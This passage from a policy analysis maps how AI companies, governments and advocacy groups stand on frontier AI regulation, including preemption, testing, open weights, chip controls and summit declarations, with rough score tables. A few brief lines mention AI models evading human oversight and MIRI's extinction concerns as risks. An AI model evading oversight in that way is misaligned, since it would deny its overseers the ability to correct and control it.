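Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. He also conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but infers that Anthropic would be roughly content with this one. That seems right, and it makes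 the draft more useful than the framework for forecasting, since a coalition depends on what its members will accept. The map should keep entries for both the framework and the draft until a revised text appears.

Anthropic may be refusing some deals too. In late October, Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. This suggests that the company cares a lot about the outcome, but it is unclear from the report whether it wanted a stricter or looser bill.

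The gap at OpenAI looks wider at first. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that while the company praised state laws, super PACs (campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums) backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily to have Congress override them. OpenAI had also once fought the California law that it now wanted to strengthen. Stan argues that the company cares less about where the rules are made than about "who holds the pen". A simpler reading is that OpenAI wants one strong federal law and will put up with state laws until it gets one. An executive's political donations, like a trade association's letters, aren't company policy. Still, they are a reason to doubt that OpenAI would defend state laws if Congress offered preemption with weak rules attached.

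OpenAI's lobbying on liability matches its public statements. In April, it testified for an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported. In July, Lehane wrote that federal testing could prevent harm, rather than "relying primarily on accountability afterward". OpenAI seems to be offering more testing before release in return for fewer lawsuits later.

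### The scores

The scores use the scales described earlier, and the last column gives the source for each date. A dash means the map has no recorded position.

| Actor | Frameworks and incident reports | Outside testing | Blocking releases | Liability | Preemption | Limits on open weights | Chip controls | International rules | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
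| OpenAI | 60 (Sep 2026) | 50 (Sep 2026) | 25 (Sep 2026) | 10 (Apr 2026) | 50 with a federal law, 15 without (Sep 2026) | 20 (Sep 2026) | – | 30 (Sep 2026) | Apr: Tech Newsday; Sep: Lehane |
| Anthropic, public position | 75 (Jun 2026) | 65 (Jun 2026) | 55 (Jun 2026) | 25 (Jun 2026) | 45 with a strong federal law, 0 without (Jun 2026) | 50 (Jul 2026) | 85 (Sep 2026) | 40 (Jul 2026) | Jun: Anthropic; Jul: Amodei's post on open weights; Sep: its exit from ITI |
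| Anthropic, draft bill | – | 50 (Oct 2026) | 35 (Oct 2026) | – | 55 (Oct 2026) | – | – | – | Hashim |
| Google | 25 (Mar 2025) | – | – | – | 60 (Mar 2025) | 15 (Jul 2026) | – | – | 2025: Carvão and colleagues; 2026: open-weights letter |
| Meta | – | 20 (Sep 2026) | – | – | 75 (Mar 2025) | 5 (Jul 2026) | – | – | 2025: Carvão and colleagues; Jul: open-weights letter; Sep: White House accord |
| Microsoft | 25 (Mar 2025) | – | – | – | – | 15 (Jul 2026) | 60 (2025) | – | Mar 2025: Carvão and colleagues; 2025: its support for the Gain AI Act; 2026: open-weights letter |
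| xAI | – | – | – | 50 (2024) | – | – | – | – | Musk's support for the California bill that Newsom vetoed |
| Mistral | 20 (2023) | – | – | – | – | 10 (2026) | – | – | 2023: its lobbying on the AI Act; 2026: its own releases |
| Leading Chinese developers | – | – | – | – | – | 10 (2026) | – | – | Their own releases |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | – | – | 10 (Dec 2026) | 10 (Dec 2026) | – | Parekh |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | 10 (Mar 2025) | 5 (Mar 2025) | – | 75 (Sep 2026) | – | – | – | 2025: Carvão and colleagues; 2026: Stan |

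Most of these scores could be off by 10 points in either direction, and some by more. OpenAI's score of 25 for blocking releases is a compromise between two readings of its position. Lehane wants shared standards for when development "should slow or stop", which could mean a strong power to intervene, but doesn't say who could order a company to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), says OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes a "procurement gate", a condition on government purchases. That would put pressure on developers without banning anything. The critique also argues that the blueprint's main requirements, including audits and evaluations, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI didn't state.

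Google's and Microsoft's 2025 scores are probably the most out of date. OpenAI was asking for similar things then and has since moved about 30 points on testing. Google may or may not have moved with it.

Mistral, a French developer, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek get a score on open weights because they publish the weights of many of their models, which is weaker evidence than a stated position. Chinese developers also have an obvious stake in chip controls, which target them, but their cell on that issue is blank because the map has no statement from them to score.

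### What each company sells

Nvidia's position has the clearest commercial explanation. It sells chips, so export controls shut it out of part of its market, and open models help it because anyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it. Parekh describes Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having been on opposite sides over China and open source all year. Chip buyers have the reverse interest. The Gain AI Act would have given American customers priority, and two of its backers, Microsoft and Amazon, buy chips in enormous quantities. Anthropic also needs a great deal of computing power, and it competes with Chinese developers who are short of it.

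Business models only partly explain companies' positions on open weights. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away. It told the White House that openness "drives down prices", which hurts companies that sell access to models far more than it hurts Meta. Anthropic sells access and releases no weights, so limits on open weights would do it little harm. But OpenAI and Google also make most of their AI money from closed models, and both signed the letter defending open ones. OpenAI's explanation is that most open models compete "on cost, control, and latency" and not at the frontier. If so, it has less to fear from them than Meta's price argument suggests. Signing is also easier when the letter accepts that open models carry risks.

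Companies that sell to the government want a quick, predictable approval process. Lehane's July post mentions getting models to government and critical infrastructure several times, and says the testing then under way lacked a consistent approach. Microsoft, which runs classified cloud services, has urged defence and intelligence agencies to use American models.

Anthropic has fared worse with the government, its biggest potential customer. In June 2026 it was in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework it published that month says that no developer should gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models. Two days after it was published, the government forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline. Hashim reads the October draft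 as an attempt at self-protection by a company that the executive branch has targeted. This explains the draft better than a loss of interest in safety would, because the provisions that shrank most were those that would give officials discretion.

Anthropic also markets itself on safety, which limits how far it can depart from that reputation. Criticism of the draft came largely from AI safety advocates, who would normally be Anthropic's allies, and within days Cimino was promising changes. Andreessen Horowitz has no such reputation to protect. The venture firm invests in young companies, whose compliance costs are large relative to revenue, so it makes sense that it opposes rules whose costs a company like Google could absorb.

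### Do the largest labs want rules that keep rivals out?

Critics have long suspected that large developers ask for regulation because they can afford to comply and their competitors can't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June framework would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted "to lock in its own dominance". When OpenAI asked California for tougher rules in August, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought safety was only part of the motive, and raised the possibility of a "regulatory moat". Both companies were also preparing to go public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) pointed out, and investors in a public offering like a business that is hard to copy.

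The companies reply that their rules exempt small developers. Lehane wants them to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt, however capable its model was.

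This answer works well for start-ups but less well for medium-sized companies. Suppose that complying costs $25 million a year whatever a company's size. A challenger earning $500 million, just over the threshold, would pay 5% of its revenue, while a market leader earning $50 billion would pay 0.05%. Scaling costs to revenue would fix most of this disparity. Anthropic proposed that for penalties but not for the cost of testing.

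The exemption might not last, either. Anthropic suggests that as training gets cheaper, governments may want a threshold based on what a model can do. That would make sense for safety, since a small developer could by then build a dangerous model, but it could bring in the developers that the companies now promise to leave out.

There is also evidence against the accusation that Anthropic wanted expensive rules to keep rivals out. Its draft bill was poorly suited to that aim. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI complained, in a comment quoted by Hashim, that self-certified auditors under the bill would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Cheap audits are bad for safety, but they don't keep competitors out. The bill's size thresholds would also exempt some of the low-cost developers that a market leader has most reason to fear.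 And if strict rules favoured incumbents in general, Google and Meta should have asked for them in 2025, but they asked for preemption.

The accusation is more convincing on chips and open weights. Chip controls slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and limits on open weights would remove free alternatives to its products. Anthropic has security arguments for both, and may well believe them. But these are the policy positions that best match its commercial interests, and neither includes an exemption for small firms. A government checking the security case would do well to get its evidence from a source that doesn't sell models.

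Karpf makes a different objection, which doesn't depend on motives. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Lehane agrees in principle, writing that today's labs "largely set their own rules" and that democratic standards should replace this. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless each drafted their own version of those standards. The first drafts in Congress are therefore likely to be close to the companies' positions, before other actors have had much effect.

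### Where developers agree and where they split

The most promising deal would override state laws in exchange for a strong federal law. If the federal law is strong enough, the recorded positions on preemption run from 45 for Anthropic to 75 for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and nobody with a recorded position wants states to keep full control of frontier safety. They disagree about what should happen without such a law. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law of its own. OpenAI also supports state laws in the meantime. A ban on state laws alone would therefore split the developers, but several might support one that came with testing rules.

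Agreement is also likely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both want them to be mandatory, and California law already makes the largest companies publish frameworks, so a federal version would require little more of them. There is also agreement on liability, at the lower end of the scale. OpenAI wants less liability than exists now, and Anthropic wants to keep what exists. Only xAI scores high, and its score dates from 2024.

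OpenAI's position and Anthropic's draft bill both score 50 on testing. The two companies are also closer on blocking releases than their public statements suggest. The gap is 30 points when OpenAI is measured against Anthropic's framework and 10 when it is measured against its draft bill. Andreessen Horowitz scores far below both companies, at least in its 2025 submission.

Developers also split on chips, where Nvidia and Anthropic are 75 points apart, and on open weights, where Anthropic is 45 points above Meta and 30 above OpenAI, the closest developer to it. No other developer shares Anthropic's position on open weights, so a rule there would need support from outside the industry. The outcome on chips is harder to predict because OpenAI, Google and Meta have no recorded position, and all three buy enough chips to have a reason to care.

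## What governments want

Governments will decide the two issues that most divide developers, chip controls and open weights. A government's row is harder to fill in than a company's because governments often apply one rule at home and ask other countries for something different. China makes its own AI providers register with a regulator but proposes a global body that couldn't inspect them. The White House rejects binding international rules, yet US export controls affect which chips a data centre in Malaysia can buy.

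Governments' scores on safety frameworks, testing, blocking releases, liability and open weights therefore reflect the rules each government applies or proposes for developers in its own market. Their scores on chips and international rules reflect what each government wants to apply across borders.

### The United States

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, stated the administration's position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He wanted other countries to buy American chips, models and data centres and adapt them to local languages and laws, with loans from US development agencies if they couldn't afford them. This position scores 0 on binding international rules.

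The score would have been about 40 in September 2024, when the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. Members must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each enforces this at home. The treaty scores slightly below the scale's midpoint because it has no rules specific to frontier models.

The White House wants light rules at home and wants Congress to override state AI laws. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge those laws in court, and March 2026 proposals to preempt existing and future ones. The administration has had more trouble settling its position on testing. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked about an order under which models would be "released in the wild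 after they've been proven safe", but the June order was voluntary. The White House scores about 5 on blocking releases for its stated policy and perhaps 35 for its conduct. The higher score reflects its June export directive against Anthropic's models.

On chips, the US government is better treated as several actors. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule about Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Foreign data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need extra licences. The rule took effect immediately, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*,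 identifies it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. In February Kratsios had criticised the Biden administration for putting partners such as India in a "supposed second tier" for chips, but the new licence requirement puts five other countries in a similar position.

The Treasury and Commerce Departments had been arguing in public the week before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice Departments replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The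 quarrel was mostly about timing, but Trump's explanation matters for forecasting because it suggests that the White House's position on chips depends partly on how trade talks with China are going.

Congress is stricter on chip exports than the administration. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access to chips, and some senators want to review licences for chip sales to China themselves. The states also need separate rows in the map, mainly because of the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws.

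### The European Commission

The Commission enforces the strictest frontier rules of any Western government. Under the AI Act it can fine the providers of general-purpose models and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. CSIS finds that the EU's computing thresholds are lower than those in American bills, and that the Commission can itself add smaller models to the list. The EU also requires developers to manage the risks of large-scale manipulation and rights violations. But the Act doesn't require outside evaluation, so the Commission scores about 40 on testing, below Anthropic's June framework.

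The EU's record on liability is mixed. A 2024 directive makes companies liable for injuries caused by defective software even if they weren't careless. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal in 2025 that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

The Commission asks relatively little of foreign governments, probably because the Act already covers any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based. It signed the Council of Europe convention on the EU's behalf. Not every member state shares its positions. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, so they need their own rows in the map.

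### China

Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This is close to a licence, and it gives China the highest score of any government here on blocking releases, about 80. Its score of 60 for testing is more misleading, because Chinese officials mostly check whether a model produces politically forbidden content, while the scale was designed for dangers such as biological weapons. Putting China and Anthropic in one coalition on testing because their scores are five points apart would therefore be a serious mistake.

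Abroad, China presents itself as the defender of international cooperation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to cut other countries off from AI, which is how Beijing sees American chip controls. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in the city. The proposal covered sharing technology and coordinating standards but did not include inspectors. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

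China's preferences on chips may be weakening, or at least changing. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent said in November that they had ordered few of them while China built its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an obvious interest in saying that the controls don't hurt American sales. If his account is true, China still wants the controls gone but may not concede much to remove them, so the coder should lower the issue's salience for China and leave China's position unchanged.

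### Britain, India and five middle powers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, under agreements with the companies. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers then spoke of making the testing agreements legally binding. They had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain therefore gets two scores on testing, 50 for what it promised and 20 for what it did.

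India briefly had one of the world's strictest policies on AI releases. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering untested AI models to the public. Start-ups protested, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement. Guidelines from November 2025 advise against a separate AI law for now. When India hosted the 2026 summit, it mainly asked for poorer countries to get affordable access to computing power and other AI resources. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) describes this as a "voluntary and non-binding framework", so even the host was not asking for much internationally.

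Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore make a reasonable group of middle powers because they signed every summit text from 2023 to 2026. In May 2024 they also joined Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and the EU in backing joint work on testing and the science of AI safety, through the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

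Their domestic AI laws have little in common. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for the most powerful models. Japan's 2025 law carries no fines, and Canada's bill died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. The group's row can therefore include only what the five asked for jointly. Singapore's interests also differ from the others' on chips, because it is the only one of the five on the new US licensing list.

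### The scores

Like the companies' scores, most of these could be off by 10 points. Some dashes mean only that the question doesn't apply, as with preemption outside the United States.

| Actor | Frameworks and incident reports | Outside testing | Blocking releases | Liability | Preemption | Limits on open weights | Chip controls | International rules | Main sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
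| White House | 15 (Sep 2026) | 25 (Jun 2026) | 5 stated, 35 in practice (Jun 2026) | – | 80 (Mar 2026) | 5 (Feb 2026) | 60 (Nov 2026) | 0 (Feb 2026) | September accord; CSIS; Kratsios; AsiaOne |
| US Commerce Department | – | 25 (Jun 2026) | – | – | – | – | 70 (Nov 2026) | – | CSIS; ABC News |
| US House of Representatives | – | – | – | – | – | – | 80 (Nov 2026) | – | ABC News |
| European Commission | 75 (Jul 2025) | 40 (Jul 2025) | 50 (2024) | 45 (2025) | – | 25 (2024) | – | 40 (Sep 2024) | AI Act; Code of Practice; Council of Europe convention |
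| China | 30 (2023) | 60 (2023) | 80 (2023) | – | – | 5 (2025) | 5 (2023) | 30 (Jul 2025) | 2023 rules; Global AI Governance Initiative; Li's proposal |
| United Kingdom | – | 50 promised (2024), 20 in practice (2025) | – | – | – | – | – | 40 (Sep 2024) | Labour manifesto; Council of Europe convention |
| India | 10 (Nov 2025) | 10 (Nov 2025) | 5 (Nov 2025) | – | – | 10 (Feb 2026) | – | 15 (Feb 2026) | November guidelines; Embassy of India, Belgrade |
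| Five middle powers, jointly | – | 20 (May 2024) | – | – | – | – | – | 20 (May 2024) | UK government |

China gets 30 on frameworks because its providers report to the regulator, not the public. It gets 5 on open weights because the government supports open-source AI, though it could quickly withdraw that support if a Chinese model alarmed officials.

### What governments signed, from Bletchley to New Delhi

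Four AI summits have each produced at least one joint text. The signatories and what they were willing to say about AI's dangers both changed considerably between summits.

| Text | Signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China | What it says about danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI has "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
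| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Builds on Bletchley |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | "Severe risks could be posed", and governments will agree where severe risk begins |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | No | Yes | "Safe" is one of seven qualities AI should have |
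| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing about safety, risk or harm |

The most specific promise came from the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Ten signatories backed the leaders' text, and 27 backed the ministers' text a day later, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk and guidelines for testing, and they counted a model's ability to evade human oversight as a severe risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* adds that they would make their national rules for managing risk compatible. China attended the ministerial meetings but stayed out of the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The ministers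 hoped to discuss proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but for nearly opposite reasons, so coding the refusals as the same position would misclassify at least one of them. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

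By the New Delhi summit, almost every government could sign the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the US endorsement notable, since the US had declined to sign in Paris, and reports that the other G7 countries, China and the EU also endorsed the text. It counts slightly more signatories than the Indian embassy's list, probably because some countries joined late, as Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* records. The embassy's list includes Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. It also includes 25 of the 27 countries that signed the ministers' text in Seoul, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, according to the UK government's list in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

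The New Delhi text is easy to sign. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and six times the governments "take note of" a charter, platform or playbook, a diplomatic phrase that doesn't imply endorsement. Officials had finished the wording before the leaders met. A revised draft went to EU delegations on 10 February as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), and the final version differs only in small corrections and the list of names. Kratsios gave the speech rejecting global governance shortly before the leaders were due to issue their statement, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States could reject global governance and still sign because the statement imposed no rules.

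### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can bind a country. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who write an annual report on the evidence, roughly as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. They are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and other groups, with its first sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

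The two UN bodies, the panel and the Global Dialogue, together deserve about 5 on the international scale, yet the White House opposes them. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, and Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that forums such as the Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". Neither body can regulate anyone, so the White House most likely objects to the UN having any say and to a debate that starts from risk. China, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main channel. The eight objectives don't cover preferences about venue, so these go in the column for other demands.

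### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The White House is much more willing to talk to China one-on-one. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said it would be the first under the Trump administration. Biden's officials held a round in Geneva in 2024.

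After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. China's account put more weight on keeping AI under human control and jointly preventing its misuse, according to Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*. A few days later, Beijing called the talks an "important pathway", The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

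*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) summarises the White House's list of results, which included tolls on international waterways and Iran's nuclear programme as well as AI. The US or China might make concessions on AI to gain something on tariffs, or the reverse, and a map that covers only AI can't show this.

In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. The Commerce Department announced its new chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports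 that the mood was warm when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the disputes over chips and export controls remained.

Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. That goes further than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence is a television interview with one side's finance minister, which is weaker than a published text. In the same interview he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

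### Where governments agree, and what a signature proves

Governments agree most on building the capacity to test models. Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their safety institutes but continued testing. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Even the New Delhi text includes a shared collection of benchmarks and tools. Testing is easy to agree on because each government remains free to ignore the results. Sharing information about incidents is similarly appealing because no government wants to mistake another country's accident for an attack.

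Both kinds of cooperation may stay shallow. Governments can exchange best practices without exchanging results, and a government that discovers that a model can break into power grids has good reasons not to tell a rival how it found out.

Governments disagree about binding rules, with recorded positions ranging from 0 for the White House to 40 for the Commission and Britain. Nobody in the table asks for an international inspector. The gap on chips is wider, with China at 5 and the House of Representatives at 80. Governments also disagree about who should lead. The United States is selling its technology to the countries that China is signing up as partners, and India wants those countries to have their own resources.

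The summit declarations give little evidence of where governments stand on any of these disputes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coder thinks a government is equally likely to favour or oppose binding rules. If 95% of supporters and 95% of opponents would sign a text like New Delhi's, a signature leaves the estimate at 50%. If a text committed governments to shared risk thresholds, and 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents would sign it, a signature would raise the estimate to 67% and a refusal would lower it to 25%. So a refusal can be more useful evidence than a signature, if the government explains it.

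The ministers' statement from Seoul tells us something about the 27 countries that signed it, but less than it seemed to at the time, because the planned thresholds were never set. The Bletchley declaration shows that in 2023 the United States, China and Britain were all willing to acknowledge the risk of catastrophic harm in writing. The New Delhi declaration shows almost nothing about what its signatories want from frontier rules, so a coder should leave most of their cells blank. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published a list of the incidents each country must report to the other, that would be better evidence of agreement than the 89 signatories to the New Delhi declaration.

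## What civil society groups want, and how standards bodies work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California, scores close to 100 on binding international rules, while no company or government scored so far is above 40. MIRI believes that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, and in November 2025 it published a draft treaty to prevent that. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, restricts some AI research and tracks AI chips to check that members comply.

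Most civil society groups ask for much less, and many have different concerns. Catastrophic-risk groups like MIRI focus on what future models might do, while civil rights and digital rights groups focus on discrimination, surveillance and free expression. Unions want a say over AI at work. Creators want consent and payment when companies use their work or likeness, and consumer groups want compensation for people harmed by products.

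The table covers two catastrophic-risk groups, two rights groups, two union federations, one creators' union and one consumer federation. It lists only the objectives on which they have a fairly clear position.

| Organisation | Scores | Basis | Main demand outside the eight objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | Blocking releases 100, international rules 95 (Nov 2025) | Draft treaty | A halt to the race towards superintelligence |
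| Future of Life Institute | Blocking releases 85 (Oct 2025), preemption 5 (2025) | Statement on superintelligence; opposition to a ban on state AI laws | A ban on developing superintelligence |
| Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) | Preemption 5 (2025), limits on open weights 10 (Mar 2024) | Opposition to the same ban; joint letter with Mozilla | Limits on how governments use AI |
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | Preemption 5 (2025) | Opposition to the same ban | A law against discrimination by algorithms |
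| AFL-CIO, the main US union federation | Preemption 5 (2025) | Opposition to the same ban | Bargaining rights over AI at work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | – | – | An EU law on management by algorithm |
| SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union | Liability 50 (Sep 2024) | Support for the California bill that Newsom vetoed | Consent and pay for digital replicas |
| BEUC, the European consumer federation | Liability 70 (Apr 2025) | Joint letter asking for new EU liability rules | Stronger consumer protection |

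Only ten of the 64 possible cells have a score. These scores are rougher than the companies', because most rest on a single document and two date from 2024. Anyone using them in a forecast should check for newer statements. The Future of Life Institute's score of 85 is the least reliable, because its statement doesn't cover the models that companies release today. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it.

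Unions and creators have blanks on the map because they put most of their effort into subjects the eight scales leave out. They may therefore trade away a frontier safety rule for something they care about more. SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO, so the map should count its power only once.

### Where the groups join

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Groups from nearly every family of civil society organizations opposed it because they wanted to keep different laws. Catastrophic-risk groups wanted to keep the new frontier safety laws, civil rights groups the state rules on discrimination, and performers Tennessee's 2024 law against copying a person's voice without permission.

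This makes the coalition strong against a blanket ban but much weaker against a narrow one. A federal law that overrode only state rules on frontier safety (50 on the preemption scale) would be a substantial loss for the Future of Life Institute but would barely affect the actors. A company that wants preemption would benefit from offering that version first.

The families want similar liability rules for different harms. The vetoed California bill covered catastrophes, and SAG-AFTRA supported it although its members' main worry is digital copies of themselves. BEUC's letter, sent after the Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal, concerned consumers who can't prove how an algorithm hurt them.

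Outside audits have the same problem. The Lawyers' Committee helped draft the AI Civil Rights Act, a Senate bill under which independent auditors would check algorithms for discrimination before and after companies use them. A group focused on catastrophic risk wants auditors to check whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Both groups ask for "independent audits", but they need different auditors and usually different bills.

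### Where they part

**Open weights.** CDT and Mozilla argued in their letter that open models let outside researchers examine AI and keep a few companies from controlling it. Catastrophic-risk groups reply that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that users can strip out its safeguards. Both sides are right about the facts but disagree about how dangerous the next open model will be. Testing could settle at least some of that disagreement, so the middle of the open weights scale, which allows publication unless tests find dangerous abilities, might attract both.

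The groups are less directly opposed on **chip controls**, because most rights groups, unions and consumer groups have said little about them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group whose work includes catastrophic risks, campaigned for the Gain AI Act in 2025. Supporters argue that controls slow down Chinese developers and give safety work more time. The strongest objection also comes from groups concerned with catastrophic risks. MIRI's treaty needs China as a partner, and years of chip controls give China's government reasons to distrust the offer and build its own chips. Digital rights groups have a separate reason for caution, since controls on rented chips work only if cloud companies identify their customers.

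**Whether extinction risk distracts from present harm.** When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers replied that talk of hypothetical risks drew attention away from exploited workers and biased systems. The usual answer is that the two concerns need many of the same rules. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people worry more about it without making them worry less about present harms. This weakens the claim about public opinion, but the experiments didn't measure effects on legislators' time or foundations' grants, which are more limited than the public's capacity to worry.

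The dispute has practical consequences when someone has to list the risks. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes how the second draft of the Code of Practice put nuclear risks and loss of human oversight in one tier and fundamental rights in another, headed "additional risks for consideration". Critics said this made addressing large-scale discrimination optional. The final text dropped the two tiers.

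### Standards bodies as actors and venues

Most groups can read a draft Code, but fewer can follow the committees that write technical standards, where similar choices come up in less obvious language.

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of Europe's national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 they set up a Joint Technical Committee on AI, called JTC 21, which writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The committee is a venue where companies, campaigners and officials argue over the text, but the two associations are also actors with their own interests. They earn money by selling finished standards, and they decide who sees the drafts. In February 2026, the European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had to refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure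 would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

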